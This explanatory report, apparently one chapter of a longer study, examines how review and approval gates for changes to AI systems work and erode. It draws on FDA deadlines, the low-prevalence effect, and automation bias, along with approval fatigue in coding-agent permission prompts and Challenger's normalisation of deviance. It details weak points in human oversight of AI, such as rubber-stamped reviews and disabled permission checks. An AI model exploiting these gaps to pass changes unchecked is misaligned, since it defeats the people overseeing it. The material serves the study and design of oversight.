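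The US drug regulator has the most developed procedure of the three. It used to send "approvable" or "not approvable" letters to companies whose drugs it was not ready to approve. FDA (2004) proposed replacing both with a single "complete response" letter, and *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (Federal Register, 2008) contains the final rule. Under current regulations, the agency normally has 180 days to review a new application and send either an approval or a complete response letter (eCFR, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*).

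A non-approval letter lists the application's deficiencies and, where appropriate, what the company would have to do about them. The company can then resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing on whether there are grounds to refuse the drug. The hearing option lets a company push for a formal decision if it thinks the agency is stalling. Under the parallel rule for biological products, which FindLaw reproduces, a resubmission must address every deficiency in the letter, and a company that withdraws may apply again later.

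Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), if the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat this as a request to withdraw. The review period is extended until the company acts, so the drug cannot reach the market through an oversight. Some comments on the draft rule objected that companies could not ask for more time. The 2012 text lets them ask and commits the agency to granting any reasonable request.

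Under this arrangement, patients may go without a drug that works while the company prepares its answer. The same kind of letter also now covers both a drug that needs a small correction and one that may never be approved, so outsiders learn less from the name of the verdict than they used to. An AI developer could keep that information by recording which way the reviewers were leaning.

### Release gates for AI systems

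Two designs from 2026 give automatic release gates more than two outcomes. In *EnterpriseVal* (2026), Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid describe one that they piloted at a large bank. Before testing a system, its owners set a minimum and a target for each measure. A system that meets every target may be rolled out across the company, and one that misses any minimum is rejected. A system in between gets a "conditional" verdict. The bank uses it with extra checks or a narrower scope, and sets a date by which the system must meet every target. This verdict is a form of approval, because the system runs in the meantime.

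The design allows for unresolved cases but handles them inconsistently. When the margin of error around a result covers both the minimum and the target, Ali and colleagues call for more samples instead of a verdict. Their algorithm, however, returns "reject" and adds a flag that the sample was too small. A committee that reads only the verdict would conclude that the change had tested badly, when there was too little evidence to tell.

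One model in the pilot, Gemini 2.5, was a close call of this kind. It scored exactly 80% for finding the credit-policy items that applied to a draft, and the target was a score above 80%. Applied mechanically, the rule made the model conditional. Nobody had recorded the sample size, and Ali and colleagues conclude that the right response would be to grade more items. They calculate that the bank would need about 196 graded items per measure to resolve a five-point gap between the minimum and the target.

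*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions using a client's documents. The gate can promote a new version, block it, send it to a consultant for review, or mark it "not evaluable". Missing evidence can lead to review or a "not evaluable" mark, but never to promotion. The gate's designers also wanted to keep "measured as bad" separate from "not measured", because averaging only the available data mixes the two.

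A simulation modeled the statistical part of the gate, which compares a new version with the old one on a set of test cases. The new version's chance of passing each case was five percentage points lower than the old one's, the same, or five points higher.

| New version | Test cases | Promoted | Sent for review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 20 | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| Worse | 200 | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
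| Same | 20 | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| Same | 200 | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| Better | 20 | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| Better | 200 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With 20 test cases, the gate held back nearly half of the versions that were no worse than before. With 200, it held back about a quarter of them and also promoted fewer of the worse versions. Changing the thresholds would only have reduced one kind of mistake by increasing the other. More test cases reduced both, so a developer whose gate leaves too many changes unresolved should check the size of its test sets before changing its thresholds.

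### Whether a third verdict only moves the threshold

For users, an unresolved change is no different from a rejected one, because neither is running. A sceptic could therefore say that the third verdict is only an indirect way of making approval stricter. In the worked example, it lowers the approval threshold from 9.1% to 2%, and a manager could get the same approvals by telling reviewers to reject everything above 2%.

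The mathematics partly supports the sceptic. In one standard method, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes as equivalent to Chow's rule, the two thresholds are two points on a single ROC curve. The curve shows, for every level of strictness, what share of harmful changes reviewers catch and what share of harmless ones they block. Adding a third verdict means using a second point on that curve, but it does not make reviewers better at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

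*Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (Chen and Le, 2026) found much the same in an experiment with automated gates. An assistant that remembers its users has to delete facts that go out of date. If a user who owns a blue sedan mentions selling it, the assistant should delete the old fact, but if the user only mentions test-driving a hatchback, the assistant should keep the fact. Chen and Le had a decision model called Jev judge 500 pairs of statements, once as a yes-or-no gate and once with a third option for remarks that only hint at a change.

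| Gate | Outdated facts deleted (of 72) | Facts deleted on a mere hint (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 93.1% | 39.2% |
| Three options | 77.8% | 15.5% |
| Yes or no, with a higher threshold | 79.2% | 17.5% |

The three-way gate prevented most of the premature deletions, but because of its better prompt and its access to what the user had originally said, not because of the third option. When Chen and Le gave a yes-or-no version the same prompt and information, it deleted 18.6% of the facts on a mere hint, against 17.5% for the three-way gate in the same test. Raising the threshold of the original yes-or-no gate also prevented nearly as many premature deletions.

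However, the two original gates were not interchangeable. In a retest at almost the same strictness, each deleted 15 of the 97 hinted-at facts, but they disagreed on 21 of 169 facts. The error rates are also uncertain. The three-way gate deleted 4.2% of the hinted-at facts that language models had labelled, but 48% of the 25 that people had labelled. The models had disagreed on most of those 25.

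Chen and Le measured only whether a gate deleted a fact. They did not follow the facts that it put on hold, and the case for a third verdict depends on what happens to those. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of harm, with the same costs as before. Approving it costs 5 on average, and rejecting it costs 9.5. Now suppose the reviewers can order a test that fails 80% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones, and that they will follow the result. Their remaining mistakes would cost

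(0.05 × 0.2 × 100) + (0.95 × 0.05 × 10) = 1.5

on average. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay and the test together cost less than about 3.5. If no test is coming, the reviewers will face the same choice next month with the same evidence and will have paid for the delay as well. In that case the sceptic is right, and they should decide now.

### Avoidance

A reviewer may get the blame for approving a harmful change or for blocking a popular product, so leaving the change unresolved is personally safer. Waiting carries no penalty for this reviewer, so d in Chow's rule is zero. Under the rule, the reviewer would then approve only if the chance of harm were below 0% and reject only if it were above 100%, so every change would stay unresolved.

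Avoiding decisions can also make a gate look better than it is. Grandvalet and colleagues trained classifiers on medical data, with a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.45 for each undecided case. On a set of liver data, one method left 3.3% of the cases undecided and got 27.4% wrong, while another left 34.5% undecided and got 15.4% wrong. The second method's total penalty was higher, at 30.9 per hundred cases compared with 28.9, though the difference was well within the variation between trials. A manager who counted only errors would have preferred the second method, even though it got about 50% of the cases right, compared with 69% for the first.

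These machines followed a formula, so they do not show how often people avoid decisions, but they do show what to measure. A developer should report the share of changes left unresolved alongside its error rates, and check how many of those changes were decided differently because of evidence that arrived during the wait. If hardly any were, the reviewers are probably using the verdict to put off decisions.

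### Backlogs and silent approval

Unresolved changes pile up if they arrive faster than staff can settle them. For example, if reviewers leave ten changes a week unresolved, staff can settle six a week, and 12 are already waiting, a newly unresolved change waits two weeks at first. After five weeks, the queue has 32 changes and the wait is more than five weeks, and after eleven weeks the wait is more than nine weeks.

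If each week of waiting adds 1 unit of loss, the delay alone moves the gate through every row of the table for Chow's rule. The approval threshold should rise from 2% to 5% and then to 9.1%, where a third verdict is no longer worth having. Reviewers who have never heard of the rule may also raise their threshold because teams complain about the delay. The gate would then approve riskier changes than before, even though nobody had decided to lower its standards.

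A change can also gain silent approval more directly. Software may treat a request as approved when nobody answers in time. A trial meant to be temporary may continue because no one is responsible for ending it. Under a conditional verdict like the bank's, the system can keep running with its original shortcomings after the deadline for reaching the target has passed.

### Keeping an unresolved change from being forgotten

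The FDA's procedure contains most of what an AI developer would need to prevent this. The FDA's letter lists what is missing, and the company seeking approval is responsible for the next step. If the company does not act within the time limit, the drug stays off the market.

For the email assistant, the record might name one engineer as the owner and require results from 500 messages with hidden instructions. It might also specify what result would lead to approval, since a panel that sees the figures before setting a standard can find reasons to accept them. If the results do not arrive within 30 days, the request lapses and the assistant stays out of users' inboxes. The team can apply again with the old record attached.

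Naming an owner makes it harder for people to assume that someone else is running the test. Stating the missing evidence discourages reviewers from deferring just to avoid a decision, because a reviewer who cannot say what would settle the question has little reason to wait. An expiry date limits the backlog only if extensions are rare. The FDA can grant extensions freely because the drug remains unapproved throughout, but a developer that keeps extending a live trial is letting the change run without a verdict.

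Defaulting to no change suits new features but can be dangerous for repairs. If the request to fix a leaking safeguard lapses after 30 days, the leak continues and no longer appears in anyone's queue. The record for a repair should therefore describe the ongoing fault and how much harm it does each week. At the deadline, the owner should have to bring the repair back to the panel, which must then install it, switch off the affected feature, or accept the fault in writing.

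## Volume, fatigue and rare faults: how reviewers lose the power to detect

A reviewer with a long queue can clear it by looking less closely at each change. The approval process then stops fewer faults, even though its rules and staff are the same and its log still records approvals as before.

### More changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

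| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, and silent approvals roughly doubled. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have approved the extra pull requests without it. A reviewer can read a sound change carefully and approve it without comment, but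 reviewers are unlikely to have read twice as many changes as closely as before.

Reviewers checked all code less thoroughly because of the size of the queue, including code written by people. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging.

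Open-source projects show much the same pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level where there were traces of AI use, and to 46% where there were none. Reviewers therefore seem to have written roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with pooled rates, and wordier code would also lower the number of comments per line.

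The share of pull requests that get any human review is less clear. Bodkin and colleagues found that this share stayed near 80% for ordinary contributions without detected AI use. It was typically about eight points lower for those with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. For accounts that submit hundreds of automated changes, the share fell from about 50% to under 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in a different set of projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

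Automated reviewers do not necessarily reduce human reviewers' workload. After projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026).

### What a steady revert rate can hide

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that someone later reverted, or undid, did not rise. It is tempting to conclude that the lost human review had been doing nothing. But the revert rate depends on three things:

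revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults that reviewers miss × share of missed faults that someone notices and undoes

The revert rate can stay the same while reviewers lose more than half of their power to detect faults. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, reviewers catch half of them, and staff later notice and revert all the rest. The revert rate is 2%. If better coding tools then cut the faulty share to 2.5%, but overloaded reviewers catch only a fifth of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 2%.

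The third term can also fall. Fewer people have read the code, so fewer can recognise a fault when it causes trouble, and staff may repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. If Anthropic's engineers had not kept testing Claude Code's word cap after release, that faulty edit would have counted as a success.

He and colleagues also looked for follow-up repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. They seem right to treat this and the revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and to say that both measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The result should lower estimates of how much short-term damage thin review does to ordinary business software, but it is very weak evidence about rare,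 severe faults, which would hardly change the revert rate even if they all passed review.

### AI-written code at the leading laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, and that the typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the productivity gain, but they are close to the right measure of a reviewer's workload, because somebody has to read them. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace with Claude.

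Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that people at Anthropic still own the final approval, although an internal version of Claude merges more than half of the code. These figures do not show how much code is waiting for a person to approve it, or how closely anyone reads it first. Bodkin and colleagues found no leading laboratory that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

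Volume may also have weakened review at ICLR, where first ratings became less informative as submissions grew.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

Reviewers also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have since found it with letters, road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

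Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport security officers. In the 2013 radiology study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that researchers had slipped into their ordinary screening work. When half the images showed a cancer, radiologists reading the same cases missed 12%. Ordinary screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

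Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who rarely see a target may demand stronger evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this shift in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People may also get into the habit of answering "absent" and do so too quickly, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives as the explanation in some circumstances. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked attention in 60 people who searched for common or rare targets, and they attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

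Haste probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, which would be expected if they made people more willing to say "present" but no better at seeing targets.

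A shift of that kind is not necessarily a mistake. A gate might receive 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful. Its reviewers, with a fixed skill of d′ = 2.12 as in the earlier example, can be more or less willing to reject changes.

| How willing reviewers are to reject | Harmful changes stopped (of 20) | Harmless changes blocked (of 980) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As suits a stream where half the changes are harmful | 17 | 142 | 145 |
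| As in the earlier example | 16 | 98 | 102 |
| As gives the fewest mistakes in this stream | 4 | 2 | 18 |

Reviewers who try only to be right as often as possible will approve 16 of the 20 harmful changes. This policy is sensible if a missed fault does no more harm than an unnecessary block, and terrible if it does fifty times as much. Real reviewers would probably apply a standard between those suited to these two cases, but ordinary experience pushes them towards leniency. If 2 in 100 changes are harmful, more than a third of runs of 50 changes contain nothing harmful, so a reviewer can go weeks without seeing a rejection proved right.

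This also complicates testing reviewers. In a test set like Jarmak's, where a third of the cases have known defects, reviewers may catch faults that they would miss in their normal queue, and reweighting the results cannot correct for that. If the effect were as large as in Wolfe's experiment, a reviewer who missed one or two of 20 harmful changes in such a test would miss six of 20 in daily work.

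The size of the effect in real approval decisions is unknown. Participants in search experiments look at a picture for seconds, while someone judging a model update has test results and perhaps several days. The closest match to the experiments is probably a reviewer scanning long code changes for a bad line.

### Drug alerts and permission prompts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be unsafe, but a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings after many have turned out not to matter.

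Many overrides are correct, however. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 alerts to doctors who treat outpatients. The doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and the researchers judged 53% of the overrides they sampled to be appropriate. That share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. An override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors have stopped reading the alerts or are overriding them because of what they know about the patient.

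Coding agents produce a similar stream of interruptions, because many of them ask before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show that they review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

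The same article reports a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

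Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since five testers in six approved the command even early in a session. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may also have other causes. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Each had also seen a long run of harmless commands by then, so rarity and repetition were acting together.

People may do better in real work. The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing manual prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The article does not compare how many safe commands the testers and the check would have blocked. Still, the 14% detection rate would have to be much higher for manual approval to be a strong safeguard.

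Users' responses to other requests suggest that they can still pay attention. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a suspicion of danger, but users still have to read a plan to reject it for that reason. A plan arrives once per task and concerns something the user wants, whereas a permission prompt may be the fortieth that day and the user wants to dismiss it.

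Users who are asked for approval too often may turn the prompts off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or approval prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off.

### Reading the AI's verdict first

Reviewers of changes to AI systems increasingly start with a model's summary or recommendation. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it and to overlook what the output omits.

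In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a simulated flight task in which all participants had the same instruments and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for participants without it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right on about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right on 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more often than not after a bad suggestion. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study cannot show exactly how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without one.

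Deferring to an automated check can be wise. In Anthropic's experiment, a person who simply obeyed the check would have stopped six times as many dangerous commands as the average tester. But if reviewers always defer, the developer may believe it has two safeguards when it has one. Suppose an automated check catches 80% of harmful changes, and a person working independently would catch half of the remainder. Together they stop 90%. If the person reads the check's verdict first and always agrees with it, they stop 80%, the same as the check alone.

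OpenAI runs AI-assisted review on all of its internal pull requests. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz names developers' over-reliance on this review as a new risk. Developers may depend on models for more than verdicts. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who now barely looks at raw code and who describes colleagues depending on models "even to perceive the world". A reviewer who has seen only a model's description of a change cannot easily catch errors in that description.

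### Tired judges

The best-known evidence that people make worse decisions later in the day comes from Israeli parole hearings. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing.

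The order of the cases was not random, though. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded less often at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern survived when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that much of the drop could occur if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. Favourable rulings took longer, so the cases heard at the end of a session would mostly be refusals.

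The broader theory, that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs out with use, has also held up poorly. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested a standard version and found an effect close to zero. Long hours surely impair people eventually, but the parole figures are a poor basis for estimating how much, and a developer should not use them to schedule approval reviews.

Even if the effect is real, its direction at an approval gate would depend on which answer is easier. A parole judge could avoid risk by refusing. For someone reviewing code, the easier answer is usually to approve, because a rejection needs an explanation and starts an argument.

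### Teams that stopped requiring review

Several software teams have stopped requiring human review for most changes after concluding that their reviewers were no longer catching much. Vercel, a web hosting company, found that 52% of approvals in its largest codebase came with no comments and that 18% took under five minutes. It now uses a model to sort changes by risk. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that none of the first 671 low-risk changes to skip review was reverted, compared with two of 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed.

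The comparison offers limited reassurance because engineers could still ask for a review, and may have done so for the changes they doubted. The sample is also small. If the true revert rate in both groups were two in 513, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no reverts among 671 changes. The figures are consistent with Vercel's conclusion that reviewing these changes achieved little, but they cover too few changes to detect a fault that appears once in several thousand.

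The results for riskier changes may matter more. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Either the lighter workload or a new label warning reviewers that a change was risky could explain the rise, but this is still some of the best evidence that overload had been suppressing detection. The share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. A person approved the one change that caused an incident, even though it carried the warning label.

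In *AI is approving our pull requests*, the customer service software company Intercom gives rubber-stamping as a reason for letting an AI reviewer approve pull requests without a human. It says people lack the time and mental capacity to review all the code its agents write, and the AI reviewer approves 19% of pull requests alone. Intercom reports that staff reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code and 5.39% of human-written ones. Those figures mainly compare AI and human programmers rather than AI and human reviewers, and people may have kept the harder tasks.

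At OpenAI, a team that began with three engineers built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. People may review its pull requests but do not have to. Lopopolo (2026) justifies this in *Harness engineering* by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". If a false approval does little harm and a delay does a lot, then under Chow's rule the team should approve nearly everything. The argument is sound for an internal tool that engineers can repair within the hour, but not for a training run, where correcting a fault may mean training the model again, or for a safeguard whose failure harms someone before anyone notices.

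Mirage moved the human check on low-risk changes to after approval. An AI reviewer can approve these changes, and people then look at every one in a weekly session, according to Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*. The session can find faults only in changes that are already running. Changes to the list of what counts as high-risk still need a person's approval first.

A team can also stop reviewing changes even though it intended to continue. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, a developer describes a client team that made human review optional but agreed that people would still look at the riskier changes. Within a few weeks, the team had stopped asking for reviews even of those. As the pressure to deliver grew, nobody made time for optional reviews.

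## Deadlines, competition and rewritten criteria: how institutions weaken gates

Gate erosion is the gradual loss of a gate's power to stop changes while its formal procedure stays in place. Review is still compulsory, and the reviewers still meet and give verdicts, but the organisation has them work to a deadline that somebody else set, or to a standard that has dropped since the last case.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

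Most of the statistical evidence on deadlines comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, those expected to improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs, reduced to 10 from 1997. Missing these deadlines put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

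In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have severe safety problems later. They defined these as withdrawal from the market for safety reasons or a black-box warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then corrected the data and still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* describes a version with two more years of data.

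| Share with a severe safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, 1993 to 2005 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
| Corrected and extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

Carpenter admitted to having missed four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many as well.

A few errors could change the result, because the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs approved near the deadline and 11 others. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. But if four of the 13 had actually been approved at another time, the shares would be 11% and 7%, a difference chance could easily explain. The two sides did disagree about when drugs were approved. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, while in Carpenter's corrected data only 28% were.

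*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) estimates that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in its fourth. There was no such rush before the deadlines began in 1992. When the limit for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals began to bunch in the tenth month instead. This is strong evidence that the deadlines affected the timing of the agency's decisions.

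The evidence that deadlines made the decisions worse is more contested. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, after adjusting for the year, the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the analysis had left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending earlier work. A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, particularly when the outcome is as rare as a drug withdrawal.

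Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals also surge at informal deadlines separate from the review clock, such as the end of a month or the days before a major holiday. December accounts for about 20% of approvals, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with 8% if the FDA spread them evenly. Drugs approved in these surges were later associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as "desk-clearing", in which officials review less strictly to finish work by a familiar date. The drugs may differ in other ways, but the pattern makes it more likely that haste does some harm.

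Carpenter and colleagues suggest that an agency might give way to a deadline because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. They also suspect that the damage happens late in the review, when officials should be settling the label and the plan for managing risks. At an AI developer, the work most vulnerable to a launch deadline might similarly be the monitoring plan, the usage limits and the triggers for undoing a change.

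The FDA can also meet a deadline by declining an application with a complete response letter. The studies follow only approved drugs, so they cannot show whether hurried officials send more of these letters as well. They also don't show that the deadlines were a mistake. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and some patients will have benefited from getting a drug more than a year earlier.

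### How damaged seals became normal at NASA

A deadline affects the decisions made near it, but accepting a fault can lower the standard for every later decision. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, and the evidence for it is a case study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up just after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

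Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings for years. Each time, NASA recorded the damage as a possible danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and flew again. After the shuttle returned safely, NASA used the damage it had survived as the standard for judging the next case. NASA therefore came to tolerate more damage in small steps, each of which seemed reasonable compared with the one before.

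Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three ways the pattern of information hid the danger. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and people took its regularity as a sign that the joint was working as predicted.

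By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. This record didn't rule out a high risk of disaster, since a vehicle with a 12% chance of disaster on every flight would have about a 5% chance of surviving 24. The record also contained no evidence about launches with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), because there had been none.

The formal safeguards stayed in place throughout. NASA classified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after damage to a backup O-ring, the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, meant to hold up flights until the problem was dealt with. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior managers responsible for the launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. The certification papers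 for Challenger's last flight, several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

Vaughan and the Commission explain this silence differently. The Commission blamed poor communication and thought it highly unlikely that the launch would have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts. In Vaughan's account, people across NASA knew about the damage but had learned to accept it. Senior reviewers depended on the booster project for data and analysis, so each higher level of review confirmed the project's conclusion. The explanations are partly compatible, because a senior manager could have known that O-rings eroded without knowing that this had formally barred six flights. But if Vaughan is right, sending more reports to senior managers would not have been enough, because someone outside the project also needed the means to test its conclusion.

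### The reversed burden of proof

The day before the launch, the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. They held a teleconference with NASA that evening, and Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

Mulloy rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger. NASA staff pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F, which seemed to weaken the link between cold and leaks.

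Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

Lund later explained the change to the Commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In earlier reviews, Thiokol had needed to show that the boosters were ready to fly. Boisjoly also testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. The engineers could not have met this new burden. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held.

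Lund first presented something close to an unresolved verdict, because the engineers did not know how far below 53°F they could safely go. That uncertainty is enough to stop a launch that requires proof of safety, but not one that goes ahead unless someone proves it is dangerous. The burden of proof can therefore decide the outcome whenever evidence is thin. Much the same happened at Sony Ericsson, where projects passed the early gates because nobody could disprove their forecasts.

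Historians of accidents study cases that ended badly, so we cannot tell from Challenger how often accepting an anomaly leads to disaster. NASA also grounded the shuttle for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the danger was clear. Vaughan found the same pattern in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, which followed years in which NASA had come to accept foam striking the vehicle. But this is not fully independent confirmation, because Vaughan worked on the staff of the board that investigated Columbia, and the board drew on Vaughan's earlier work.

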